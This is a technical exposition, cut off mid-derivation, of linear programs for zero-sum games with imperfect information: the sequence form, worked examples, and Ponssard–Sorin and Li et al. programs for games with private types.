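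The inequalities in Koller and Megiddo's program list the possible results of player 2's minimisation. But with player 2's strategy also in sequence form, the minimisation is itself a small linear program. For a fixed x, player 2 solves

```
minimise    (Aᵀx)ᵀy
subject to  Fy = f,  y ≥ 0
```

Its dual has one variable for each row of F, and together these variables form a vector v:

```
maximise    fᵀv
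subject to  Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx
```

The entries of v can have either sign. To see how the two problems are related, take any y and v that satisfy their constraints. Then

fᵀv = (Fy)ᵀv = yᵀ(Fᵀv) ≤ yᵀ(Aᵀx) = xᵀAy.

The inequality holds because no entry of y is negative. Every permitted v therefore gives a lower bound on player 1's payoff, whatever player 2 does. By the duality theorem, the highest such bound equals the minimum payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1.

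Player 1's problem is now a maximum over x of a maximum over v, and two maximisations in a row are the same as one maximisation over both vectors:

```
maximise    fᵀv
subject to  Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx
            Ex = e,  x ≥ 0
```

This is the compact program. It is linear because player 2's variables y have disappeared, and with them the products of unknowns. The fixed vector Aᵀx has become a variable one, but it only ever stood alone on the right-hand side, so the constraints stay linear when x varies. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, takes the same route from max-min problem to single program. Von Stengel goes the other way round: start with player 1's best response to a fixed y, take the dual and then let y vary, which gives player 2's program:

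```
minimise    eᵀu
subject to  Eᵀu ≥ Ay
            Fy = f,  y ≥ 0
```

The two compact programs are duals of each other. If E and F are each a single row of ones, so that x and y are ordinary mixed strategies, the programs reduce to the linear programs for a payoff table.

### What the dual variables measure

The vector v has an entry v₀ for the empty sequence and an entry v(h) for each information set h of player 2. The objective fᵀv equals v₀.

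The inequalities Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx are easier to read one at a time. For a sequence σ of player 2 that ends with a move at h, the column of F has a 1 in the row for h and a −1 in the row of every information set that comes next after σ. Moving the negative terms to the right gives

v(h) ≤ (Aᵀx)(σ) + the sum of v(k) over the information sets k that come next after σ.

There is one such inequality for every move at h, so v(h) can be at most the smallest of the right-hand sides. Player 2's most damaging move at h gives exactly that value. The inequality for the empty sequence has v₀ on the left and adds up the values v(h) for player 2's first information sets on the right. The constraints thus reproduce the backward best-response computation for all x at once, whereas Koller and Megiddo's subroutine had to repeat it for each candidate x.

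The number v(h) is the part of player 1's total payoff that depends on what player 2 does at h and later, assuming player 2 makes the moves that lead to h. It includes the chance probabilities and player 1's own weights, so an information set that chance moves rarely allow play to reach tends to have a small v(h) even if the stakes there are high. Dividing v(h) by the probability of reaching h gives the average payoff once play has arrived there.

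If player 2 does best to avoid h, v(h) can fall somewhat below its upper limit without reducing v₀. The program then does not require player 1 to play well if h is reached. Miltersen and Sørensen modify the program to fix this in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*.

Farina's version leaves out the empty sequence and sets the total weight at each of a player's first information sets to 1. The objective is then the sum of v(h) over the opponent's first information sets. In three-card Kuhn poker, player 2 has six of these, one for each combination of player 2's card and player 1's first action, so player 1 maximises the sum of six numbers. The two versions have the same solutions.

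### Solving the worked example

In the worked example, let v₁ belong to the information set where player 2 chooses p or q, and v₂ to the one where player 2 chooses s or t. Reading down the columns of A and F gives player 1's program:

```
maximise    v₀
subject to  v₀ ≤ 2x(∅) + x(L) + 2x(C) + 4x(D) + v₁ + v₂     (∅)
            v₁ ≤ 2x(RU) + 3x(RV)                            (p)
            v₁ ≤ 4x(RU) −  x(RV)                            (q)
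            v₂ ≤ 4x(C) + 6x(D)                              (s)
            v₂ ≤ 10x(C) + 3x(D)                             (t)
            x(∅) = 1
            x(L) + x(R) = x(∅)
            x(C) + x(D) = x(∅)
            x(RU) + x(RV) = x(R)
            x ≥ 0
```

The program is small enough to solve by hand. The choices in branch 1 do not affect those in branches 2 and 3, so the two parts can be maximised separately.

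In branch 1, moving weight from RV to RU lowers the limit for p and raises the limit for q. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which requires 4x(RV) = 2x(RU), so U gets two thirds of the weight of R. Then v₁ = (7/3)x(R). Each unit of weight on L contributes only 1, so player 1 puts all the weight on R, which gives v₁ = 7/3.

For the choice between C and D, write c for x(C). The fixed part 2c + 4(1 − c) and v₂ together come to the smaller of 10 − 4c, if player 2 chooses s, and 7 + 5c, if player 2 chooses t. The two are equal at c = 1/3, where both are 26/3. The value is

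v₀ = 2 + 7/3 + 26/3 = 13.

Player 1's security strategy is to choose R and then U with probability 2/3, and to choose C with probability 1/3. Branch 3 contributes v₂ = 16/3. That branch occurs with probability 0.2, so player 1 averages (16/3)/0.2 = 80/3, or about 26.7, when play reaches it.

Going back to the payoffs in the tree provides a check that makes no use of duality. On branch 1, player 1 averages (2/3)(10) + (1/3)(15) = 35/3 if player 2 chooses p, and (2/3)(20) + (1/3)(−5) = 35/3 if player 2 chooses q. Branch 2 brings (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(20) = 50/3. On branch 3, the average is (1/3)(20) + (2/3)(30) = 80/3 against s, and (1/3)(50) + (2/3)(15) = 80/3 against t. Branch 4 always pays 5. Whatever player 2 does, the overall average is

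0.2 × (35/3 + 50/3 + 80/3) + 0.4 × 5 = 11 + 2 = 13.

This shows that player 1 can secure 13 but leaves open whether another strategy could secure more. Player 2's program settles that. Its variables are u₀, u₁ for the choice between L and R, u₂ for C and D, and u₃ for U and V. Since player 2 always has y(∅) = 1, the program is

```
minimise    u₀
subject to  u₀ ≥ 2 + u₁ + u₂                (∅)
            u₁ ≥ 1                          (L)
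            u₁ ≥ u₃                         (R)
            u₂ ≥ 2 + 4y(s) + 10y(t)         (C)
            u₂ ≥ 4 + 6y(s) + 3y(t)          (D)
            u₃ ≥ 2y(p) + 4y(q)              (RU)
            u₃ ≥ 3y(p) − y(q)               (RV)
            y(p) + y(q) = 1,  y(s) + y(t) = 1,  y ≥ 0
```

Player 1 can move twice on branch 1, so the inequality for R carries the number from the later information set back to the earlier one. Player 2's best strategy is to choose p with probability 5/6 and s with probability 5/9. Player 1 has the following options against this strategy.

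| Player 1's choice | Contribution to the payoff |
|---|---|
| L | 1 |
| R, then U | 2(5/6) + 4(1/6) = 7/3 |
| R, then V | 3(5/6) − 1/6 = 7/3 |
| C | 2 + 4(5/9) + 10(4/9) = 26/3 |
| D | 4 + 6(5/9) + 3(4/9) = 26/3 |

Player 1 can collect at most 7/3 from the first decision and 26/3 from the choice between C and D, plus the 2 from branch 4. The total is again 13, so no strategy of player 1 can guarantee more.

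Player 2's probability of 5/9 depends on branch 2, even though player 2 never moves there. If branch 3 were the whole game, player 2 would choose s with probability 7/9, which would make C and D equally good for player 1. But player 1 cannot tell branch 3 from branch 2, where D's payoff is 10 higher than C's. To offset this, player 2 has to choose t more often, which makes D less attractive in branch 3.

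Solving one of the two programs is enough. As von Stengel notes, standard algorithms usually return a dual solution along with the primal one, and the dual solution proves that the answer is optimal. For player 1's program, the multipliers that the solver returns for the inequalities p, q, s and t are player 2's weights 5/6, 1/6, 5/9 and 4/9. They also measure how sensitive the value is to the payoffs. If both payoffs after p rose by 1, the right-hand side of the inequality for p would rise by 0.2, and the value would rise by 0.2 × 5/6 = 1/6. Player 1 would then choose U with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3.

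### How large the program is

For a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the size of the compact program is linear in the size of the game tree. Von Stengel attributes this theorem to Romanovsky's note and to his own 1996 paper. Miltersen and Sørensen credit the method to Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, who published a paper on it in 1994.

The proof only requires counting. Player 1's program has a variable for each of player 1's sequences, one for each of player 2's information sets, and v₀. It has an equation for each of player 1's information sets, one more for the empty sequence, and an inequality for each of player 2's sequences. Neither player has more sequences or information sets than the tree has points. Each information set or sequence adds at most two non-zero entries to E or F, and each ending adds at most one to A.

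In Kuhn's poker with eight cards, the three linear programs compare like this (leaving out the conditions that variables are non-negative):

| Program | Variables | Equations and inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 6,562 | 65,537 |
| Sequences for player 1, plans for player 2 | 34 | 65,553 |
| Sequences for both | 50 | 50 |

The compact program's matrix A has 33 × 33 = 1,089 cells, but only 280 are non-zero, one for each ending of the game. E and F add 49 non-zero cells each. The count in the theorem includes only these non-zero cells. The total number of cells in A is the product of the two players' numbers of sequences and can grow with the square of the tree's size, so a computer should store only the non-zero ones.

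Interior-point methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, but that time can grow considerably faster than the program's size, so the linear bound on size does not guarantee a linear solving time. The theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. Without that assumption, the sequence form leads to a linear complementarity problem, which is of the same size but harder to solve.

The more serious limit is that the theorem gives the program's size relative to the size of the tree, and a short set of rules can produce a gigantic tree. If two players each draw one card from a pack of 52, there are 2,652 possible deals. If each draws five, there are about 4 trillion. Each player still has only about 2.6 million hands to plan for, so if the betting is simple, the variables and constraints for each player's own strategy number in the millions. But the matrix A needs separate entries for each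 compatible pair of hands. Repetition also makes the tree grow quickly. If two players each choose between two moves and see the result, ten rounds produce about a million histories, and thirty rounds produce about 10¹⁸.

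## How do private types enter the linear program?

When chance draws the types and each player then moves only once, the game tree is shallow, so a linear program can list types and moves directly. Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Sylvain Sorin published such programs between 1974 and 1980, before von Stengel's 1996 paper.

### One informed player, who moves first

*A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) treats a game in which chance draws a type r with probability p(r) and shows it to player 1, who makes a move i. Player 2 sees i but not r and replies with j, and player 1 receives g(r,i,j). The High–Low game has this form, and player 2 has nothing to decide if player 1 passes.

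Let x(i|r) be the probability that player 1 makes move i with type r. Player 2 can choose a separate reply to each move, so player 1 faces a separate worst case after each one. Let u(i) be the amount that move i contributes to the total payoff:

```
maximise    sum over i of u(i)
subject to  u(i) ≤ sum over r of p(r)·g(r,i,j)·x(i|r)    for every move i and reply j
            sum over i of x(i|r) = 1                     for every type r
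            x(i|r) ≥ 0
```

In the High–Low game, suppose player 1 bets on High with probability 1 and on Low with probability 1/3. The bets contribute 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 if player 2 calls and (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 if player 2 folds. Player 1 passes only with Low, and those passes contribute −1/3. The total is 1/3, the value found earlier from the table of plans.

If player 1 has K types and I moves, and player 2 has J replies to each move, the program has KI + I variables and K + IJ constraints. If player 1's type is one of 52 cards and each player has two moves, the program has 106 variables and 56 constraints.

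Ponssard also used the program to describe what player 1's move gives away. Let λ(i) be the total probability of move i. A player 2 who knows player 1's strategy and sees move i should believe in type r with probability p(r)x(i|r)/λ(i). Averaged over the moves with weights λ(i), these beliefs give back the prior. The converse also holds: player 1 can produce any collection of beliefs that averages to the prior, by choosing

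x(i|r) = λ(i) × (belief in r after i) / p(r).

Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, calls this the splitting lemma and credits it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Player 1's problem then becomes geometric. Each belief has a payoff, which is the most player 1 could get by choosing a move without knowing the type, with player 2 replying as harmfully as possible. The value of the game is the value at the prior of the lowest concave function that lies on or above the graph of these payoffs.

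If h is the probability of High, a pass is worth 2h − 1 and a bet is worth the smaller of 1 and 4h − 2. The better of the two is −1 at h = 0, rises to 0 at h = 1/2 and reaches 1 at h = 3/4. A straight line between the points at h = 0 and h = 3/4 has height 1/3 at h = 1/2. So player 1 should pass only with Low, and should bluff with a third of the Low cards so that player 2 believes High has probability 3/4 after a bet.

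The picture also shows that with K types, player 1 never needs to randomise over more than K moves, however many are available, because any point on the upper boundary is an average of at most K points of the graph. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) reports the same limit for differential games, in which the players steer a system in continuous time. At each decision point, the informed player needs at most K actions and the uninformed player at most K + 1. These limits make it practical to compute strategies for models as large as one of a football play.

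### Types on both sides

Ponssard and Sorin (1980), in *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, gave both players types. Chance draws r for player 1 with probability p(r) and, independently, s for player 2 with probability q(s). Each player sees only their own type. They then choose i and j without seeing each other's choice, and player 1 receives g(r,s,i,j). If x(i|r) and y(j|s) are the move probabilities, the expected payoff is the sum over all r, s, i and j of

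p(r) q(s) g(r,s,i,j) x(i|r) y(j|s).

Fix x and consider player 2's most damaging reply. What player 2 does with one type places no restriction on what player 2 does with another, so the minimum of the whole sum is the sum of a separate minimum for each s. And for each s, some single move j attains the minimum. Writing v(s) for player 1's expected payoff against type s, we get

```
maximise    sum over s of q(s)·v(s)
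subject to  v(s) ≤ sum over r and i of p(r)·g(r,s,i,j)·x(i|r)    for every s and j
            sum over i of x(i|r) = 1                             for every r
            x(i|r) ≥ 0
```

Player 1 chooses one distribution over moves for each of their types, and the program includes one variable for the worst-case payoff for each opposing type. If each player has ten types and three moves, the program has 40 variables and 40 constraints, while each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete plans.

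This is the compact program of the sequence form, apart from a scale factor. Each pair of a type r and a move i is a sequence of player 1, and each type s is an information set of player 2. The earlier dual variable v(h) included the probability of reaching h, so it equals q(s)v(s) here.

The two formulations differ when play continues after the first move. Ponssard and Sorin allow such games, but i and j then stand for complete plans for the rest of the game, and the number of plans can grow exponentially. Their strategies are behaviour strategies with respect to the type and mixed strategies with respect to all later play.

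### Moving the priors out of the matrix

In the program above, the prior p multiplies the payoffs inside the constraints. Ponssard and Sorin removed it by changing variables. Instead of the probability of move i given type r, they used the probability that chance draws r and player 1 then plays i:

α(r,i) = p(r) x(i|r).

The program becomes

```
maximise    sum over s of q(s)·v(s)
subject to  v(s) ≤ sum over r and i of g(r,s,i,j)·α(r,i)    for every s and j
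            sum over i of α(r,i) = p(r)                     for every r
            α(r,i) ≥ 0
```

The substitution works because x(i|r) is always multiplied by p(r) in the payoff constraints. It appears elsewhere only in the equation for its own type, and multiplying that equation by p(r) changes the right-hand side from 1 to p(r). The coefficients on the left are now only payoffs, ones and zeros. Player 1's prior is now on the right-hand side, and player 2's prior is in the objective.

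To play the solution, player 1 divides α(r,i) by p(r). The numbers α(r,i) add up to 1 over all types and moves, so they form a probability distribution, unlike the weights of a realisation plan in the sequence form. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017) also multiply the prior into their variables in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, and their program for a one-round game is the same as this one.

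Player 2's program is the dual, with β(s,j) for the probability of drawing s and playing j:

```
minimise    sum over r of p(r)·w(r)
subject to  w(r) ≥ sum over s and j of g(r,s,i,j)·β(s,j)    for every r and i
            sum over j of β(s,j) = q(s)                     for every s
            β(s,j) ≥ 0
```

### How the value changes with the priors

Let V(p,q) be the value of the game. For a fixed p, the constraints of player 1's program don't involve q, so the feasible pairs (α,v) are the same for every q. For each pair, the objective is linear in q, so V is a maximum of linear functions of q and is therefore convex in q. Similarly, player 2's program shows that V is a minimum of linear functions of p and is therefore concave in p.

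To interpret concavity, suppose a fair coin decides which of two decks supplies player 1's card. If both players see the coin, player 1's expected payoff is the mean of the two decks' values. If neither sees it, player 1 faces the averaged deck and can do at least as well by averaging the two solutions α. To play this average, player 1 looks at the card, works out how likely it is to have come from each deck, and uses those probabilities to draw which deck's strategy to follow. Player 1 does no worse without seeing the coin because player 2 can no longer adapt to the deck.

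Ponssard and Sorin also proved that V is piecewise bilinear. This means that the sets of possible p and possible q can each be divided into finitely many straight-edged pieces so that, whenever p and q each stay within one piece, V is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p.

A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner, where some set of constraints holds with equality. There are finitely many such sets, and each gives a formula for its corner. The corner's coordinates are linear in p, because p appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints, and the objective there is bilinear in p and q. Whether the corner satisfies the other constraints depends only on p, while whether another feasible point has a better objective value depends only on q, because we test this by comparing the objective with the coefficients of the constraints. Both conditions are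 linear inequalities, so each formula is valid for all p in one polyhedron combined with all q in another. Extending the boundaries of all these polyhedra produces the required pieces.

On each pair of pieces, player 1 can use a solution α that is linear in p and does not depend on q. Player 1 then mixes over the same moves throughout the pair. Player 1 may therefore need only a rough idea of the opponent's prior to play optimally, although having no prior is a different problem.

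### An example: 3/4 against 1/2

Ponssard and Sorin illustrate their theorem with a game in which each player has two types. To begin with, let player 2 have type 1 for certain. Player 1's payoffs are

| Player 1's type and move | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, top | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1, bottom | 1 | −1 |
| Type 2, top | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2, bottom | 1 | 2 |

Let player 1's two types be equally likely. Write B₁ and B₂ for the values of α(r,i) that belong to the bottom row, so each lies between 0 and 1/2. The top row earns nothing, and the program reduces to

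```
maximise    v
subject to  v ≤  B₁ +  B₂     (Left)
            v ≤ −B₁ + 2B₂     (Right)
```

Raising B₂ helps in both lines, so B₂ = 1/2. The limits are then 1/2 + B₁ and 1 − B₁, which meet at B₁ = 1/4, giving a value of 3/4. Dividing by the prior gives the strategy, in which type 1 plays bottom half the time and type 2 always plays it. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/4 by choosing Left and Right with equal probability. Type 1 then gets 0 from either row, and type 2 gets 3/2 from the bottom row.

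Requiring both types to use the same strategy is equivalent to hiding the type from player 1. The bottom row is then worth 1 on average against Left and 1/2 against Right, so player 1 plays bottom, player 2 plays Right, and the value is 1/2. If both players see the type instead, type 1 can get only 0, because player 2 answers the bottom row with Right, and type 2 gets 1, because player 2 chooses Left. The average is again 1/2.

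| Who learns player 1's type | Value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 |
| Player 1 only | 3/4 |
| Both players | 1/2 |
| Player 2 only | 0 |

The two games worth 1/2 fall short of 3/4 for different reasons. With a hidden type, player 1 plays the bottom row even when the type is 1, and then loses a dollar if player 2 plays Right. With a public type, player 1 avoids that loss, but player 2 can choose Left whenever the type is 2, so player 1 gets only 1. When only player 1 knows the type, player 2 has to guard against both types with the same mixture of Left and Right. Player 1 still gets 0 when the type is 1, as in the public game, but gets 3/2 instead of 1 when the type is 2.

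Neither restricted game could have been worth more than 3/4. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) states the general rule that, in zero-sum games, better information never hurts the player who has it and never helps the opponent. The informed player can always ignore the extra information, so the payoff that player can guarantee cannot fall. This argument fails in games that are not zero-sum, because an opponent who knows that a player is informed may respond in a way that hurts both.

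The table also shows that learning the type is worth 1/2 to player 1 if player 2 knows it, but only 1/4 if player 2 does not. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that opposing players' information is complementary in this way under certain conditions.

A player's best use of a fact can reverse depending on whether the opponent also knows it. *The Large Space of Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Peski and Renault, 2019) gives an example in which the state is Blue or Red with equal probability. In Blue, the top row pays player 1 0 in both columns, and the bottom row pays −3/5 and 1. In Red, the top row pays 1 and −3/5, and the bottom row pays 0 in both columns. If both players know the colour, player 1 should play top in Blue and bottom in Red, and the value is 0. If only player 1 knows it, player 1 should play bottom in Blue and top in Red, which earns 1/5 on average whichever column player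 2 chooses.

Type 1 randomises in Ponssard and Sorin's game even though the players move simultaneously and player 2 cannot react to the bottom row. The payoff in the top row is 0 in either column, so player 2's choice matters only if player 1 has played bottom, and player 2 can choose as if bottom had already appeared. In *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, Ponssard and Sorin use this observation to treat the game as one where player 1 moves first, which lets them apply Ponssard's description in terms of beliefs. Bottom has total probability 3/4, and given bottom, type 1 has probability 1/3. At that belief, Left and Right both give player 2 an expected loss of exactly 1.

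The same belief marks the kink in the value when the prior changes. Let p now stand for the probability of type 1.

| p | Only player 1 knows | Same strategy for both types | Both players know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to p = 1/3, player 1 does best by playing bottom with both types and gains nothing from the private information. Above 1/3, the value is 3(1 − p)/2. The two restricted games agree at p = 1/2 only by coincidence.

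In the full example, player 2 can also have type 2, in which case the bottom row pays 1 against Left and −1 against Right for both of player 1's types, and the top row still pays 0. Let q be the probability that player 2 has type 1. If q is at most 1/2, the value is 0 for every p. If q is above 1/2, the value is 2q − 1 times the value in the second column of the table. For p = 1/2 and q = 3/4, the value is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The kinks lie at p = 1/3 and q = 1/2, so the values at nine points (p equal to 0, 1/3 or 1, and q equal to 0, 1/2 or 1) determine the function, and only two of these values are nonzero.

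When p is above 1/3 and q is above 1/2, player 1's solution is B₁ = (1 − p)/2 and B₂ = 1 − p. These are linear in p and independent of q, as the theorem guarantees. The move probability for type 1 is (1 − p)/(2p), which is not linear in p, so the pattern would be harder to see in the original variables.

Ponssard and Sorin point out that piecewise bilinearity depends on the players using their types. If neither player can use their type, player 1 has a single distribution x(i) for all types, and the products p(r)q(s) stay in the constraints. In the example, the bottom row is then worth 1 against Left and 3(1 − p)q − 1 against Right. The value stops being 0 when (1 − p)q exceeds 1/3, and this boundary is a curve, so dividing p and q into finitely many intervals cannot match it.

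### When the types are correlated

So far chance has drawn the two players' types independently, unlike the cards in Kuhn's poker. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) quotes Sorin and Shmuel Zamir's view that dependence "seems to be rather the typical case", because a type usually includes its owner's beliefs about the opponent. If two types of player 1 hold different beliefs about player 2's type, both derived from a common prior, the two players' types cannot be independent.

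Let π(r,s) be the joint probability of the types. The linear program hardly changes:

```
maximise    sum over s of v(s)
subject to  v(s) ≤ sum over r and i of π(r,s)·g(r,s,i,j)·x(i|r)    for every s and j
            sum over i of x(i|r) = 1                               for every r
            x(i|r) ≥ 0
```

Here v(s) includes the probability of s, so the objective is a plain sum. Each coefficient π(r,s)·g(r,s,i,j) is an entry of the sequence-form payoff matrix. The same derivation works because player 2 still minimises separately for each type. Ponssard and Sorin's second paper gives this program in slightly more general notation, where chance draws a state and each player learns which group of states contains it. The numbers of variables and constraints are the same as with independent types.

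Correlation between the types affects the value of the game. In the full example, suppose the type pairs (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2), with player 1's type listed first, each have probability 1/3, and (1,2) never occurs. If player 1 plays bottom half the time with type 1 and always with type 2, then v(1) is at most 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 for Left and −1/6 + 2/3 = 1/2 for Right, and v(2) is −1/3. The total, 1/6, is the value of the game. Player 1 has type 1 with probability 1/3, and player 2 has type 1 with probability 2/3. If chance drew the types independently with these probabilities, the value would be 1/3. The pair (2,1), the only one in which the bottom row has a payoff of 2, would then occur with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3.

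The change of variables now removes only part of the prior from the constraint matrix. The prior π(r,s) factors into the probabilities p(r) of player 1's type and the conditional probabilities Q(s|r) of player 2's type. Substituting α(r,i) = p(r)x(i|r) moves p(r) to the right-hand side, but Q(s|r) stays in the matrix. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, trace this factorization to Mertens and Zamir.

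V is still concave in p if Q stays fixed, and convex in player 2's own probabilities if the conditional probabilities of player 1's type given player 2's stay fixed. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, prove both statements for one-move games, which they recommend solving in sequence form. However, changing p while Q stays fixed generally also changes player 2's probabilities and what each type of player 2 believes about player 1. So when types are correlated, one cannot vary p and q separately, as one can when types are independent.

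Concavity in player 1's type probabilities does not cover averaging over different Q, as the example shows. Suppose player 1's type 1 still has probability 1/3 and always faces player 2's type 1. If player 1's type 2 also always faces player 2's type 1, the value is 1. If it always faces player 2's type 2, the value is 0. Averaging these two priors gives the case with three equally likely pairs, whose value is 1/6, less than the two values' average of 1/2.

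Piecewise bilinearity survives only within families of priors. Arrange π as a table with a row for each type of player 1 and a column for each type of player 2. Two priors with no zeros belong to the same family if multiplying whole rows and whole columns turns one into the other. With two types on each side, such changes leave the ratio

π(1,1)π(2,2) / (π(1,2)π(2,1))

unchanged. Independent priors all have ratio 1 and form a single family, while correlated priors fall into infinitely many others. Ponssard and Sorin prove that each family divides into finitely many pieces on which V is linear along the directions that change only the row factors, and linear along those that change only the column factors.

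These directions are not the ordinary coordinates, so V can have a more complicated formula. In the example without the pair (1,2), write π₁, π₂ and π₃ for the probabilities of (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2). If π₁ is less than half of π₂, and π₃ is between π₂ and 1.5 times π₂, then

V = 3π₁ − 2π₁π₃/π₂.

For probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, this comes to 0.05. Changing only player 1's row factors keeps π₃/π₂ constant, and changing only player 2's column factors keeps π₁/π₂ constant. The formula becomes linear in both cases, but it still contains a quotient over all joint priors.

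## Do private types really break the standard construction?

In a repeated Bayesian game, chance draws the types once, and the players then play the same stage game several times with those types. Li and colleagues studied the zero-sum version in a paper circulated in 2017 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2019. They say that a linear program based on the sequence form computes security strategies when the number of stages is finite, but that von Stengel's own program "can not be directly used" because both players' strategies depend on their types.

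Li and colleagues present a correct program, but the reason they give for needing it is wrong. Types drawn from a known prior are chance moves, which von Stengel's theorem already covers. Writing out the general program for this game and changing variables twice produces exactly their program.

### The program for T stages

As in the one-round game, chance draws the types r and s independently, with probabilities p(r) and q(s). At each of T stages, the players choose moves i and j simultaneously and then announce them. Player 1's payoff is the sum of g(r,s,i,j) over the stages. The players do not see the payoffs.

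Let h be the public history, the list of all moves both players have announced so far. Player 1 chooses each move i with probability σ(i|r,h), given the type r and the history. Li and colleagues multiply these probabilities along the history, as the sequence form does, and also multiply by the prior p(r). Let α(r,h) be the resulting product for player 1's moves in h, and let α(r,h,i) also include the next move i. Before the first stage, α(r,∅) = p(r). If player 1 then plays i and player 2 plays j, the new history is hij and its weight is α(r,h,i). This weight does not depend on j, but player 2's move leads to a new decision, at which player 1 can react to j.

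The second ingredient is player 1's worst-case future payoff. Let u(s,h) be the least that player 2 with type s can leave player 1 from history h onwards, weighted by the numbers α. After the last stage it is zero. Before that,

u(s,h) = min over j of the sum over i of [ u(s,hij) + sum over r of g(r,s,i,j)·α(r,h,i) ].

The sum over i stands inside the minimum because player 2 chooses j before seeing i. Turning the minimum into one inequality for each j gives the program in their Theorem 2:

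```
maximise    sum over s of q(s)·u(s,∅)
subject to  u(s,h) ≤ sum over i of [ u(s,hij) + sum over r of g(r,s,i,j)·α(r,h,i) ]

for every type s, history h and move j
            sum over i of α(r,h,i) = α(r,h)     for every type r and history h
            α(r,∅) = p(r),  α(r,hij) = α(r,h,i),  α ≥ 0
            u(s,h) = 0 after the last stage
```

To play the solution, player 1 uses σ(i|r,h) = α(r,h,i)/α(r,h). A matching program gives player 2's strategy.

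Li and colleagues prove the theorem by working backwards from the last stage. There, player 2's choice is a small minimisation problem, whose dual is a maximisation over u. The previous stage's problem has the same form, with the last stage's maximum inside it. Raising a later u only loosens the earlier inequalities, so one joint maximisation gives the same result as the nested ones. Repeating this step back to the first stage gives the whole program.

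### The same game as a tree

Two stages are enough to compare this with the general method. In the tree, chance draws r and s, player 1 chooses i, and player 2 chooses j without seeing i. Both players then learn both moves and choose i′ and j′ in the same way. At the end, player 1 receives g(r,s,i,j) + g(r,s,i′,j′).

Player 1 has one information set for each type r at the first stage, and one for each combination (r,i,j) at the second. The strategy can therefore depend on the type, because the sequence form gives every information set its own move probabilities. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) similarly describe a player's task, in poker for example, as a tree of decision points, where the player acts, and observation points, where a signal arrives. In a repeated Bayesian game, the first signal is the player's own type, and the later ones are the opponent's announced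 moves.

Player 1's sequences are ∅, (r,i) and (r,i,j,i′). A sequence contains only the player's own moves, here i and i′. The labels r and j distinguish moves made at different information sets. Player 2's sequences are ∅, (s,j) and (s,i,j,j′). Neither player forgets a type or an announced move, so both have perfect recall.

The general program for player 1 is then

```
maximise    v₀
subject to  v₀ ≤ sum over s of v(s)
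            v(s) ≤ sum over i of v(s,i,j)                       for every s and j
            v(s,i,j) ≤ sum over r and i′ of
                p(r)q(s)[g(r,s,i,j) + g(r,s,i′,j′)]·x(r,i,j,i′)   for every s, i, j and j′
            x(∅) = 1
            sum over i of x(r,i) = x(∅)                         for every r
            sum over i′ of x(r,i,j,i′) = x(r,i)                 for every r, i and j
            x ≥ 0
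```

Nothing in this linear program is specific to games with types. The first three lines follow the rule for reading Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx one inequality at a time. After player 2 plays j with type s, the next information sets are those labelled (s,i,j), one for each i. The equations for x(r,i) have the same form as x(L) + x(R) = x(∅) and x(C) + x(D) = x(∅) in the worked example with four branches. Player 1 had two separate first decisions there, between L and R and between C and D, and has one for each type here.

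The number of sequences also grows only linearly with the number of types. With K types, I moves for player 1 and J moves for player 2, player 1 has KI(1 + IJ) sequences besides the empty one. Ten types and three moves for each player give 300. After merging, each type alone has 81 complete plans (three first moves, and then a choice among three moves for each of player 2's three possible first moves). A plan for all ten types picks one of these for each type, so there are 81¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹, such plans.

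### From the general program to Theorem 2

The first change of variables removes the priors from the payoff coefficients. It is the one that Ponssard and Sorin used for a single round, applied to every sequence. Assume that every type has positive probability, since types with probability zero can be dropped. Set

- α(r,i) = p(r)·x(r,i) and α(r,i,j,i′) = p(r)·x(r,i,j,i′)
- w(s) = v(s)/q(s) and w(s,i,j) = v(s,i,j)/q(s).

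At the optimum, v₀ equals the sum of the v(s), so that sum can replace it in the objective. The program becomes

```
maximise    sum over s of q(s)·w(s)
subject to  w(s) ≤ sum over i of w(s,i,j)
            w(s,i,j) ≤ sum over r and i′ of [g(r,s,i,j) + g(r,s,i′,j′)]·α(r,i,j,i′)
            sum over i of α(r,i) = p(r)
            sum over i′ of α(r,i,j,i′) = α(r,i)
            α ≥ 0
```

The second change deals with the timing of the payoffs. The general program attaches the whole payoff to the end of the game, while Theorem 2 adds it up stage by stage. In the inequality for w(s,i,j), the first-stage payoff g(r,s,i,j) multiplies α(r,i,j,i′) for every i′, and these weights add up to α(r,i). The first stage therefore contributes

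c(s,i,j) = sum over r of g(r,s,i,j)·α(r,i),

whatever the players do at the second stage. Let u(s,i,j) = w(s,i,j) − c(s,i,j), and write u(s) for w(s), since no payoffs have come in before the first stage. Substituting gives

```
maximise    sum over s of q(s)·u(s)
subject to  u(s) ≤ sum over i of [ u(s,i,j) + sum over r of g(r,s,i,j)·α(r,i) ]
            u(s,i,j) ≤ sum over r and i′ of g(r,s,i′,j′)·α(r,i,j,i′)
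```

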